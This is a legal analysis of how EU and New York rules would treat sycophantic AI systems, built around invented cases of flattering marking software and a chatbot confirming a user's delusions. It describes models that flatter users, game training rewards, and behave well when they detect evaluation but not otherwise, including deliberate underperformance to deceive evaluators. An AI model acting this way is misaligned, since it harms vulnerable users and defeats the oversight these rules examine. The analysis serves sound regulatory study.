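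Article 15 would treat deception and reward hacking in a similar way. If the software resisted pressure when it recognised a test but gave in to real pupils, it would not be performing consistently. If it had learned to reward length because the essays examiners preferred were long, it could score well in tests and then fail once pupils discovered that padding worked. In both cases, the authority could point to a fall in accuracy without explaining the model's internal workings.

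Legislators can also write rules that avoid the word "error". The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It includes systems that were not designed to make such images, if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similarly worded rule on flattery would easily cover the marking software, and the company could not defend itself by saying that the software works as designed.

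### Correcting and monitoring the software in use

Article 20 requires the company to immediately bring its software into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to inform the schools, once it considers or has reason to consider that the software does not comply with the Act. The NIST framework contains no duty as strong. The phrase "reason to consider" makes it risky to ignore complaints, since a head teacher's letter listing the 54 raised marks would probably be enough to trigger the duty.

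But this duty depends on whether giving way counts as an error under Article 15. If it doesn't, and the instructions are complete, the company has no breach to correct, however many marks its software raises. It would still have to investigate and inform the authorities if it became aware that the software endangered pupils' fundamental rights.

The school's main duties are in Article 26. As the European Commission summarises them, deployers must use a system according to its instructions, assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it, monitor its operation on the basis of the instructions, and act on the risks they identify. If the instructions don't mention objections, the school could comply without counting the raised marks. This is unfortunate, because teachers are most likely to hear from pupils how they got a better mark. If the school has reason to think the software endangers pupils'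 rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and notify the company and the authorities.

A school that provides a public service must also assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The school must tell pupils that an AI system helps to decide their marks, so more of them may realise they could argue with it.

The company is responsible for post-market monitoring. Article 72, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still complies. Performance means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the company cannot meet this duty by checking only that the software is online and that pupils like it.

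Whether the monitoring detects the problem would depend on which essays the company checks. Suppose it asks teachers to re-mark 100 essays at random, without seeing the software's marks. They would agree with about 85 of the marks. A shortfall of five from the declared 90 could easily be chance, so the company would probably miss the problem. If the teachers re-marked 100 disputed essays instead, they would agree with only about 63 of the marks. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the company would detect the problem.

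The Act does not specify which of these samples the company must take. Every provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for it, with a list of required elements, by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A recital says this will give providers more flexibility to adapt the plan to their organisation. The change will also give them more freedom to leave out disputed marks.

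### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
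- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unearned marks could qualify as a reportable incident only if they breached fundamental rights obligations. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in education, so the example in which minority pupils gained far less from objecting might count, if the company established a link between the software and the outcome. Ordinary grade inflation almost certainly would not count, even if the flattery affected every school that uses the software.

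The company would normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It has to inform the authorities before changing the software in a way that might obscure the cause. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night. A provider dealing with a serious incident under Article 73 could make such a change just as quickly, but would have to inform the authorities first.

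The European Commission was due to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025. Its *AI Act* (2025) notice of 26 September announced a draft and a reporting template, and the law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives 7 November as the deadline for comments. No final version seems to have followed. For behavioural failures, the most useful addition would be an example showing whether many small distortions, none serious for any one person, can together count as an incident.

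### The timetable and the missing standards

The 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, including marking students' work, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators adopted the amendment more than a year after the GPT-4o episode but did not change the wording of Article 15. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU mostly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the high-risk rules demand too much, but the lack of substantive change also left the uncertainty about flattery unresolved.

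The new dates leave it unclear when the duties to monitor systems and report incidents, in Articles 72 and 73, start to apply. The postponement names only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 12, 14, 15, 20 and 26, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, therefore treats these two articles as having applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. On the same literal reading, they would already apply to the marking software.

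Legislators probably did not intend this. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is unclear which systems the duties would cover today. Monitoring is also meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The September 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring plans makes most sense if providers need the plans that December. Even so, a cautious provider might start monitoring now, since the text supports the earlier date.

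The official reasons for the delay include late harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk requirements. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard so far. It covers quality management systems, meaning the provider's internal procedures, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its software is accurate or robust.

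The people drafting the remaining standards could settle much of the argument about errors in practice by including a test in which a user objects without giving a reason. The Commission could do the same in its guidelines. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines on complying with the high-risk duties will follow. One example of software that gives in to users would show companies how the Commission reads Article 15, although courts would not have to agree.

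Once the duties begin, breaches of most of them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. National authorities will usually enforce the rules, but the Commission's AI Office will generally do so if one company develops both the model and the system. The AI Office would therefore oversee marking software that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would oversee a start-up's product built on the same model.

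Software that reaches the market before the duties begin gets special treatment, and it may escape them for years.

| Marking software | When the postponed duties apply |
|---|---|
| First sold on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Sold earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Sold earlier, unchanged, for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
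| Sold earlier, unchanged, for other users | Never, on the present text |

The rule in the second row could discourage companies from fixing flattery. Suppose the company starts selling its software to private schools in 2027 and discovers the flattery in 2028. If it retrains the software to correct this, an authority might treat the retraining as a significant change in design, and the company would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. It can keep selling the software without meeting those requirements if it leaves the software unchanged. The Act does not specify how much retraining counts as significant, so the company may decide that changing nothing is safest.

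## The EU rules for general-purpose chatbots

Most chatbots that flatter people are general assistants, which the AI Act does not class as high-risk, so its duties on accuracy, logs and post-market monitoring do not apply to them. They do fall under Article 5, which bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to manage large-scale risks. Either could apply to flattery, but mainly when it does serious damage.

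In an invented case, someone with a long-standing psychotic illness tells a general-purpose chatbot that colleagues seem to be following them home. The chatbot replies that the pattern is too consistent to be a coincidence. Over six weeks the user brings new evidence, and the chatbot confirms each piece. The user concludes that their psychiatrist is part of the plot, stops taking their medication and ends up in hospital. The developer did not want this outcome, but it had trained the chatbot on ratings from people who liked being agreed with.

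### The elements of the two bans

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. It binds providers and deployers, and covers general-purpose systems as well as those built for one task. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority.

The main guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over interpretation. The Commission advises reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high. A ban applies only if all its elements are present and a plausible causal link connects them.

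| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Purpose or effect | Materially distorting someone's behaviour | The same |
| Decision | The person is appreciably less able to make an informed decision and takes one they would not otherwise have taken | No separate test of informed decision-making |
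| Harm | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | The same |

### Techniques that nobody intended

The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly enough for the ban to cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", because the system itself can deploy the technique. On this reading, the word does not rule out the hospital case, where nobody meant the assistant to manipulate anyone. A model may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulative answers can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second cause is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy. A footnote to the passage cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study of models that progress from flattery to tampering with their own rewards.

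However, the Commission does not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not say how rare behaviour must be to count as incidental. OpenAI found that about 5 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A provider could call that rate incidental, but on a service that sends 100 million replies a day, it would amount to 5,000 such replies.

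The outcome would therefore probably depend on what the provider had done to prevent such replies. A company would have a good defence if it tested for sycophancy before release, watched for it afterwards and fixed what it found. Its defence would be much weaker if it released an update without testing for sycophancy, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The ban formally applies to outputs, but this exception gives companies a reason to adopt the same processes that a monitoring duty would require.

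An authority might avoid the argument about purpose by relying on deception. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it is unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". The European Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers presenting false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. The assistant falsely told the user that colleagues were following them, and the user acted on it.

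The provider would probably answer that the assistant had hallucinated. The Commission accepts that a system that incidentally presents false information may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users of its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive contexts such as health. But hallucination describes this case poorly, because the assistant would have been unlikely to raise the idea of being followed if the user had not suggested it first.

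The guidelines are clearer about models that deceive their developers. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The ban may apply to such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely. If the assistant had challenged delusions in tests but confirmed them for real users, the authority could cite this nearly identical example. The Commission adds that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance on the task, which is one form of reward hacking. Reward hacking that harms nobody, such as cheating on a coding test, is outside the ban.

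### Krook's criticism

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the ban will do much about harm that builds up over long conversations. He discusses a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. The ban would apply if Eliza had purposefully manipulated the man, but Krook calls this "an exceptionally high bar". The company wanted to offer an engaging and friendly product, and the man's death did not serve even its interest in keeping his attention. The man was already in despair, so it would also be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

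The Act's wording addresses part of this criticism. Krook describes the ban as covering techniques that have the "objective" of distorting behaviour, but Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so. An authority therefore need not show that anyone intended to change the user's behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to promote healthy living that pushes some users into dangerous exercise. If users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend this outcome.

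The answer is incomplete, because "or the effect" applies to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" applies to the technique. The Commission's guidelines address this by allowing the system's own learned behaviour to count as purposeful. A court could still decide that only a person can have a purpose, and the advice to read the bans narrowly would support that decision. Krook himself suggests a looser test, in which the Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, based on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft. He accepts that harm of this kind is arguably foreseeable now that the Belgian case is public.

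His point about causation is harder to answer, especially when the assistant flatters the user. The ban applies only if the user makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, but a flattering assistant endorses something the user already half believes. The provider can therefore argue that a person who suspected a plot would have stopped the medication anyway.

The authority would not have to disprove the provider's argument with certainty, because the Commission accepts a plausible or reasonably likely link. It could cite the live chats in which Cheng and colleagues found that approval left people more convinced they were right. But those participants were discussing ordinary conflicts, and repeating the experiment on people in a psychotic episode would be unethical. The logs might be better evidence. If the user wrote in week two that they would keep taking the tablets, then changed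 their mind after the assistant linked the psychiatrist to the plot, the provider's argument would look much weaker.

#### The average user and the foreseeable one

The provider could also object that most people would not abandon medical treatment because a chatbot agreed with them. Authorities normally ask how a system affects an average member of the group concerned, a test the European Commission borrows from consumer law. But the Commission allows them to examine the effect on specific individuals when that test works badly, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. Flattery by a chatbot is highly personalised because its content comes from the user.

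The ban also excludes harm from external factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knows nothing about. The illness in the hospital case is external in this sense, but providers can predict that some users will have such an illness. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users do, which would make it hard for any large provider to argue that it could not foresee this.

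Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be a weak defence. The Act separately requires providers to ensure that people know this, and the Commission regards such notices as a way to reduce the risk of deception. But the user in the hospital case knew throughout that they were talking to a machine. Krook argues that notices may even deepen trust, citing a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when it was labelled as using AI.

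#### What counts as significant harm

A hospital stay after six weeks of reinforced delusions would very probably count as significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm. It considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour.

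*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, considers Article 5 of limited use against companion chatbots, partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines do include psychological harm, but the Commission concedes that it is harder to measure, so the main problem is proving it. If the user had spent the six weeks at home, frightened but still taking the medication, an authority would need evidence that the fear itself did serious damage. It would also need to identify a decision that the assistant had distorted, such as the decision to stop going to work.

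On the Commission's reading, the case against the assistant is fairly strong if its provider had no serious safeguards against reinforcing delusions, but doubtful if reasonable safeguards failed.

### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) looks easier to use because it omits the word "purposefully". The user's illness probably counts as a disability, since the European Commission includes long-term mental impairments. The Commission also defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability, which suggests that an authority need not prove intent here either.

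The difficulty is that the assistant did not single this user out. A sycophantic model agrees with users whether they are well or ill. The Commission says that when a practice works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, authorities should instead apply the manipulation ban and take the vulnerable person's situation into account there. One of its examples suggests a broader view. In that example, a chatbot talks to all kinds of users, including migrants, picks up on the migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremist violence in response to their queries. The chatbot was not built for migrants but treats them differently, and an authority would have to show something similar about the assistant.

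The exploitation ban also protects only people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness does not qualify because anyone can experience it, although the manipulation ban may still apply. Someone who first developed delusions while using the assistant might not qualify either, because they had no long-term impairment when the conversations began.

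A passage on biased systems could matter more for monitoring. In the Commission's view, a system that is inadvertently biased against poor people does not automatically exploit them, but a provider does if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to take corrective measures. If the same reasoning applied to flattery, providers would come close to having a duty to correct it. A company could be exploiting people with psychosis if its own data showed that its assistant was confirming their delusions and it left the assistant unchanged.

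That reasoning might tempt a company not to look, though less so under the manipulation ban, where what the provider could reasonably have foreseen counts as well as what it knew. The European Commission also expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to act before release, through safe design, technical safeguards, user controls and clear information. But Article 5 does not oblige a provider to search live conversations for flattery or to report what it finds.

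### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 comes closer to a monitoring duty. It has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties do not apply to a pharmacy chain that puts such a model in its app, or to the developer of a small model, even if that model is highly sycophantic.

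A systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, with significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An assistant that confirms delusions across hundreds of millions of users might pose such a risk, but a single user's hospitalisation is not enough.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show that they comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. In early 2026 the EU set up a taskforce of signatories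 to help put the Code into practice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

#### Harmful manipulation and propensities

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must keep working on the model until the risk is acceptable.

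The Code defines harmful manipulation more narrowly than the ordinary sense of the phrase, which would seem to describe what the assistant did. Under the Code, it means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, directed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, as in a campaign to swing an election. The assistant had no strategy and confirmed one person's private fear. Even if it did the same to 50,000 people, each with a different fear, nobody would have targeted them as a population.

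Public health is a more promising basis. CSET notes that providers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and must consider both a model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. CSET mentions the tendency to hallucinate, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, adds misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

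The Code's list of propensities includes a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive. It does not name sycophancy or reward hacking. Both fit under misalignment with human intent, because the model does something its developer did not want, and the list is not exhaustive. The omission still matters in practice, because a safety team that relies on the list will be reminded to consider deception but not sycophancy.

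Even if flattery counts as a propensity, the Code treats propensities only as possible sources of systemic risk. If a provider found that its model flattered users but reasonably concluded that the flattery would not cause large-scale harm, the Code would not require it to change the model. Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships is not enough on its own to determine whether that sycophancy would cause such harm.

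When signatories evaluate a model, they must reduce the risk that it deceives the evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. This is especially useful for behavioural failures, because a model that recognises it is being tested can make every later safeguard look unnecessary.

#### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, signatories must gather information to check that systemic risks remain acceptable. They can use sources such as user feedback, reporting channels, incident reports and outside researchers. Replaying real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does, would reveal much more about the assistant than user feedback, but the provider chooses the methods.

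Before release, signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes a description of how they intend the model to behave, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. The AI Office can compare this description with the company's own monitoring results. No authority could do so in April 2025, when outsiders could compare the Spec only with conversations that users chose to publish.

The rules on serious incidents may apply to the hospital case even if the wider behaviour is not a systemic risk. As under the high-risk rules, the provider would have 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, and less time for graver incidents. BCLP notes a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The provider first has to learn of the harm and see a reasonably likely link to its model. It would more probably hear of the harm from a relative, a doctor or a lawyer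 than from a user's thumbs-down rating.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its options include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Requests for information may be the most useful of these powers for dealing with flattery. The Commission could ask a provider how often its assistant confirms users' delusions, how it counted the cases and what it changed as a result.

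Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The later date therefore applies to GPT-4o.

### Flattery below both thresholds

Most flattery is too mild for Article 5, and a provider can often argue that it is too mild for Article 55 as well. If the user is well and the colleagues are merely unfriendly, the assistant may hear one side of the story, agree that the colleagues are jealous and suggest cutting them off. The user could then lose two friendships that an apology might have saved. The experiments by Cheng et al. point to this sort of harm, but an authority would struggle to call it significant.

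The European Commission confirms that Article 5 bans manipulative systems only if they are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One of its examples of a system outside the ban is a companion designed to seem human, which keeps users more engaged without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A company could deliberately make its assistant mildly flattering, to keep people talking, without breaking the ban.

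Consumer law does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make transactional decisions they would not otherwise make. This might cover flattery that persuaded someone to renew a subscription, but it would not cover flattery that persuaded them to drop a friend, because ending a friendship is not a transaction.

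The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, but it is unclear whether an assistant that talks to one user at a time counts as one. The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the Act in 2027. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, although several general laws may apply to them.

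### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission has since proposed two laws that could fill part of the gap. It presented one of them, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reports.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that the proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions if minors can access them. Under Article 14, providers would have to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A provider could breach this duty without intending to create dependency. Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies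 would be exempt from the monitoring. For minors, this would come much closer than the AI Act to a duty to monitor general assistants for behavioural failures.

It would still cover flattery only when the flattery fosters dependence. A 15-year-old who objects once and then gets a false answer about antibiotics has not become dependent on the chatbot. Roeingh also points out that consistently agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend, and that they can result from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address. A provider might respond by removing pet names and "I missed you" messages while continuing to reward agreement in training. Under the general wording on system behaviours, that should not be enough if the agreement itself creates dependence. But the provider would have to predict when attachment becomes dependence, and nobody has clearly defined that point.

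A more concrete rule would, by default, bar chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Stored profiles can make models more sycophantic, so this rule might also reduce flattery. The safety exception is necessary because without it, a chatbot could miss the danger to a child who had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

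The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also protect adults. In October 2025, a committee of the European Parliament had called for new consumer rules under this name and backed a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, according to MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025).

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it would cover every trader with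 an online interface. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

This wording could cover flattery better than Article 5 of the AI Act does, because it requires neither a purposeful technique nor significant harm. A provider could object that an interface consists of buttons, menus and notices, not the model's replies. "Operate" is arguably broad enough to include the replies, since a chatbot's interface consists of little else. The provider could also point to the word "otherwise", which implies that deception and manipulation matter only when they distort economic behaviour. On that reading, the advice to drop two friends would again fall outside the law.

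The Commission could narrow the uncertainty later, because the proposal would let it add to a blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law. It could, for example, blacklist assistants that praise any purchase the customer seems to want. The proposal would also extend the test for vulnerable consumers to those in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. A recently bereaved person might qualify, although the AI Act's exploitation ban would probably not protect them.

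Rules on addictive design are the other possible route. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU proposals to use the term in their operative provisions. According to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 东方财富网, media that had seen a draft reported shortly before publication that it covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use, and that it would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use.

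A switch to turn off flattery would be a weak remedy, because people who enjoy agreement have little reason to use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the proposal's new bans but similarly argues that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. A rule that made frankness the default would at least require users to ask if they wanted more praise.

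The text may change considerably. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position as of mid-November 2026. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

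## New York's ban on flattering minors

New York has enacted a rule that names flattery and applies whether or not anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act has no such rule. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which from 1 January 2027 forbids companies to provide twelve "unsafe" chatbot features to users under 18. The list includes sexual content, encouragement of suicide, and outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Levy (2026) reported the signing for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. While the bill awaited signature, the law firm Fox Rothschild expected it to make New York the first state to prohibit such features outright.

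### Operators and their chatbots

The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), binds operators, meaning anyone who provides a covered chatbot to a user. If a pharmacy chain offers a flu chatbot built on a laboratory's model, the chain is the operator. The laboratory is an operator only for chatbots it provides to users itself. The duty therefore falls on the company less able to fix flattery. The chain can't retrain the model, but it can test the chatbot, rewrite the system prompt and demand better terms from the laboratory.

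The law covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That definition describes every general assistant, although the law calls the systems it covers "AI companions". New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, is much narrower. As the law firm AGG explains in *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, that law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

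Common Sense Media, a campaign group that helped write the bill, explains the wider scope in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It says that more young people use general chatbots than companion chatbots, and that a child who starts with homework and moves on to personal problems may come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

The exceptions are narrow. Tools that a business uses internally are exempt. Chatbots used only for customer service or product information, or only for efficiency, research or technical assistance, are also exempt if they cannot respond on any other topic. The pharmacy's chatbot would be exempt if it could discuss only opening hours and stock. If it also advises a 16-year-old on treating flu, the chain would have to argue that medical advice is information about its products. Schools have no exemption of their own. A homework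 tutor might count as research assistance, but not if it can also discuss the pupil's friends.

### Age checks and penalties

An operator may provide the twelve features to a New York user only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. A company that never asks about age can meet the first condition but fails the second. In effect, an operator has to treat everyone whose age it hasn't checked as a minor.

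The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main business lobby, criticised an earlier version of the bill for combining an "actual knowledge" standard with universal age checks. The two are in tension, though an operator can satisfy both by checking every user's age.

Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, an operator can't rely on a user's own statement of age unless the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterward.

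*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must verify users' ages, but a company can avoid the checks by removing all twelve restricted features for everyone in New York. Adults would then lose some features they may want, such as a chatbot's ability to play a character or remember their illnesses. Few would complain openly about losing flattery, which OpenAI's Model Spec already tells its models to avoid by default.

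Only the attorney general can sue. Possible penalties include court orders, damages, surrender of profits, and up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, but flattery alone wouldn't make a company's data unlawful.

The law doesn't define a violation. Suppose a chatbot flatters 1,000 New York users of unknown age, three times each. If providing the feature is a single violation, the maximum penalty is $25,000. If each user counts as a violation, it is $25 million, and if each reply does, it is $75 million. A court would probably impose far less than the largest figure, but a company has to plan without knowing how violations are counted.

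### No threshold, no definition, no duty to monitor

The law defines 14 terms, but not flattery or sycophancy, and it sets no minimum level of severity. A feature is unsafe if it generates flattering outputs "at any point" during an interaction, so one compliment in a forty-message conversation could be enough. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the minor believed the compliment, acted on it or was harmed by it.

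The law bans "design features", which it identifies by the outputs they generate, without mentioning intention. A tendency that a model learned from a company's choice of training signals would therefore probably qualify, even if one remark would not prove the tendency. An operator might argue that one stray remark is not a feature. This argument has some force, because unplanned behaviour, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, is not obviously part of a design. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, is also uncertain whether a single unexpected output could create liability.

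The law doesn't require operators to test for flattery, count cases, keep logs, investigate complaints or report anything. It regulates only what their systems output, so monitoring is only a way to avoid liability.

The ban may still be a strong incentive. The knowledge requirement applies to the user's age and not to the flattery, so an operator can't defend itself by saying that it never checked for flattery. But an operator that does check gets little credit. Suppose it has 200,000 conversations a day with New York users of unknown age, and 0.5 per cent are sycophantic, roughly the share that Anthropic's figures on personal guidance imply for Claude. That is 1,000 a day. If monitoring and retraining halve the rate, 500 remain, each of which may be a violation, and the company now has a record of them. A good monitoring programme might persuade the attorney general not to sue or a court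 to reduce the penalty, but the law guarantees neither.

The law covers other behavioural failures less fully. It bans features that are deceptive about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". A feature counts as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, so nobody has to prove that a model meant to mislead. But the law doesn't cover deception about other subjects unless the attorney general adds a deceptive feature to the list of banned features by regulation. It covers reward hacking only when the result is a feature on that list, as it is when a model learns to flatter its raters.

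The law also bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Like the similar rule in the EU's proposed KIDS Act, this may indirectly reduce the flattery that stored profiles encourage, but New York's version has no exception for safety. Brinsa relays the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

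### How the safety limit disappeared

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in January 2026, originally covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The first amended version, 9051-A, removed the comparison with the user's safety, so the bill would ban much more flattery. The final version, 9051-B, kept the change.

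| | January bill | 9051-A | 9051-B, now law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Only if put above the user's safety | All | All |
| Chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" | Unsafe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Developers of the chatbot | Open to private lawsuits | Named, but under no duty | Not named |
| Promoting serious physical harm to others | Unsafe | Unsafe | Not on the list |

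Industry groups had asked for some of the changes. In February CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked legislators to let only the state enforce the law. The Business Council asked for the same, objected to making developers liable, and pointed out that under the ban on pronouns a shopping assistant could not say "I found three options for you".

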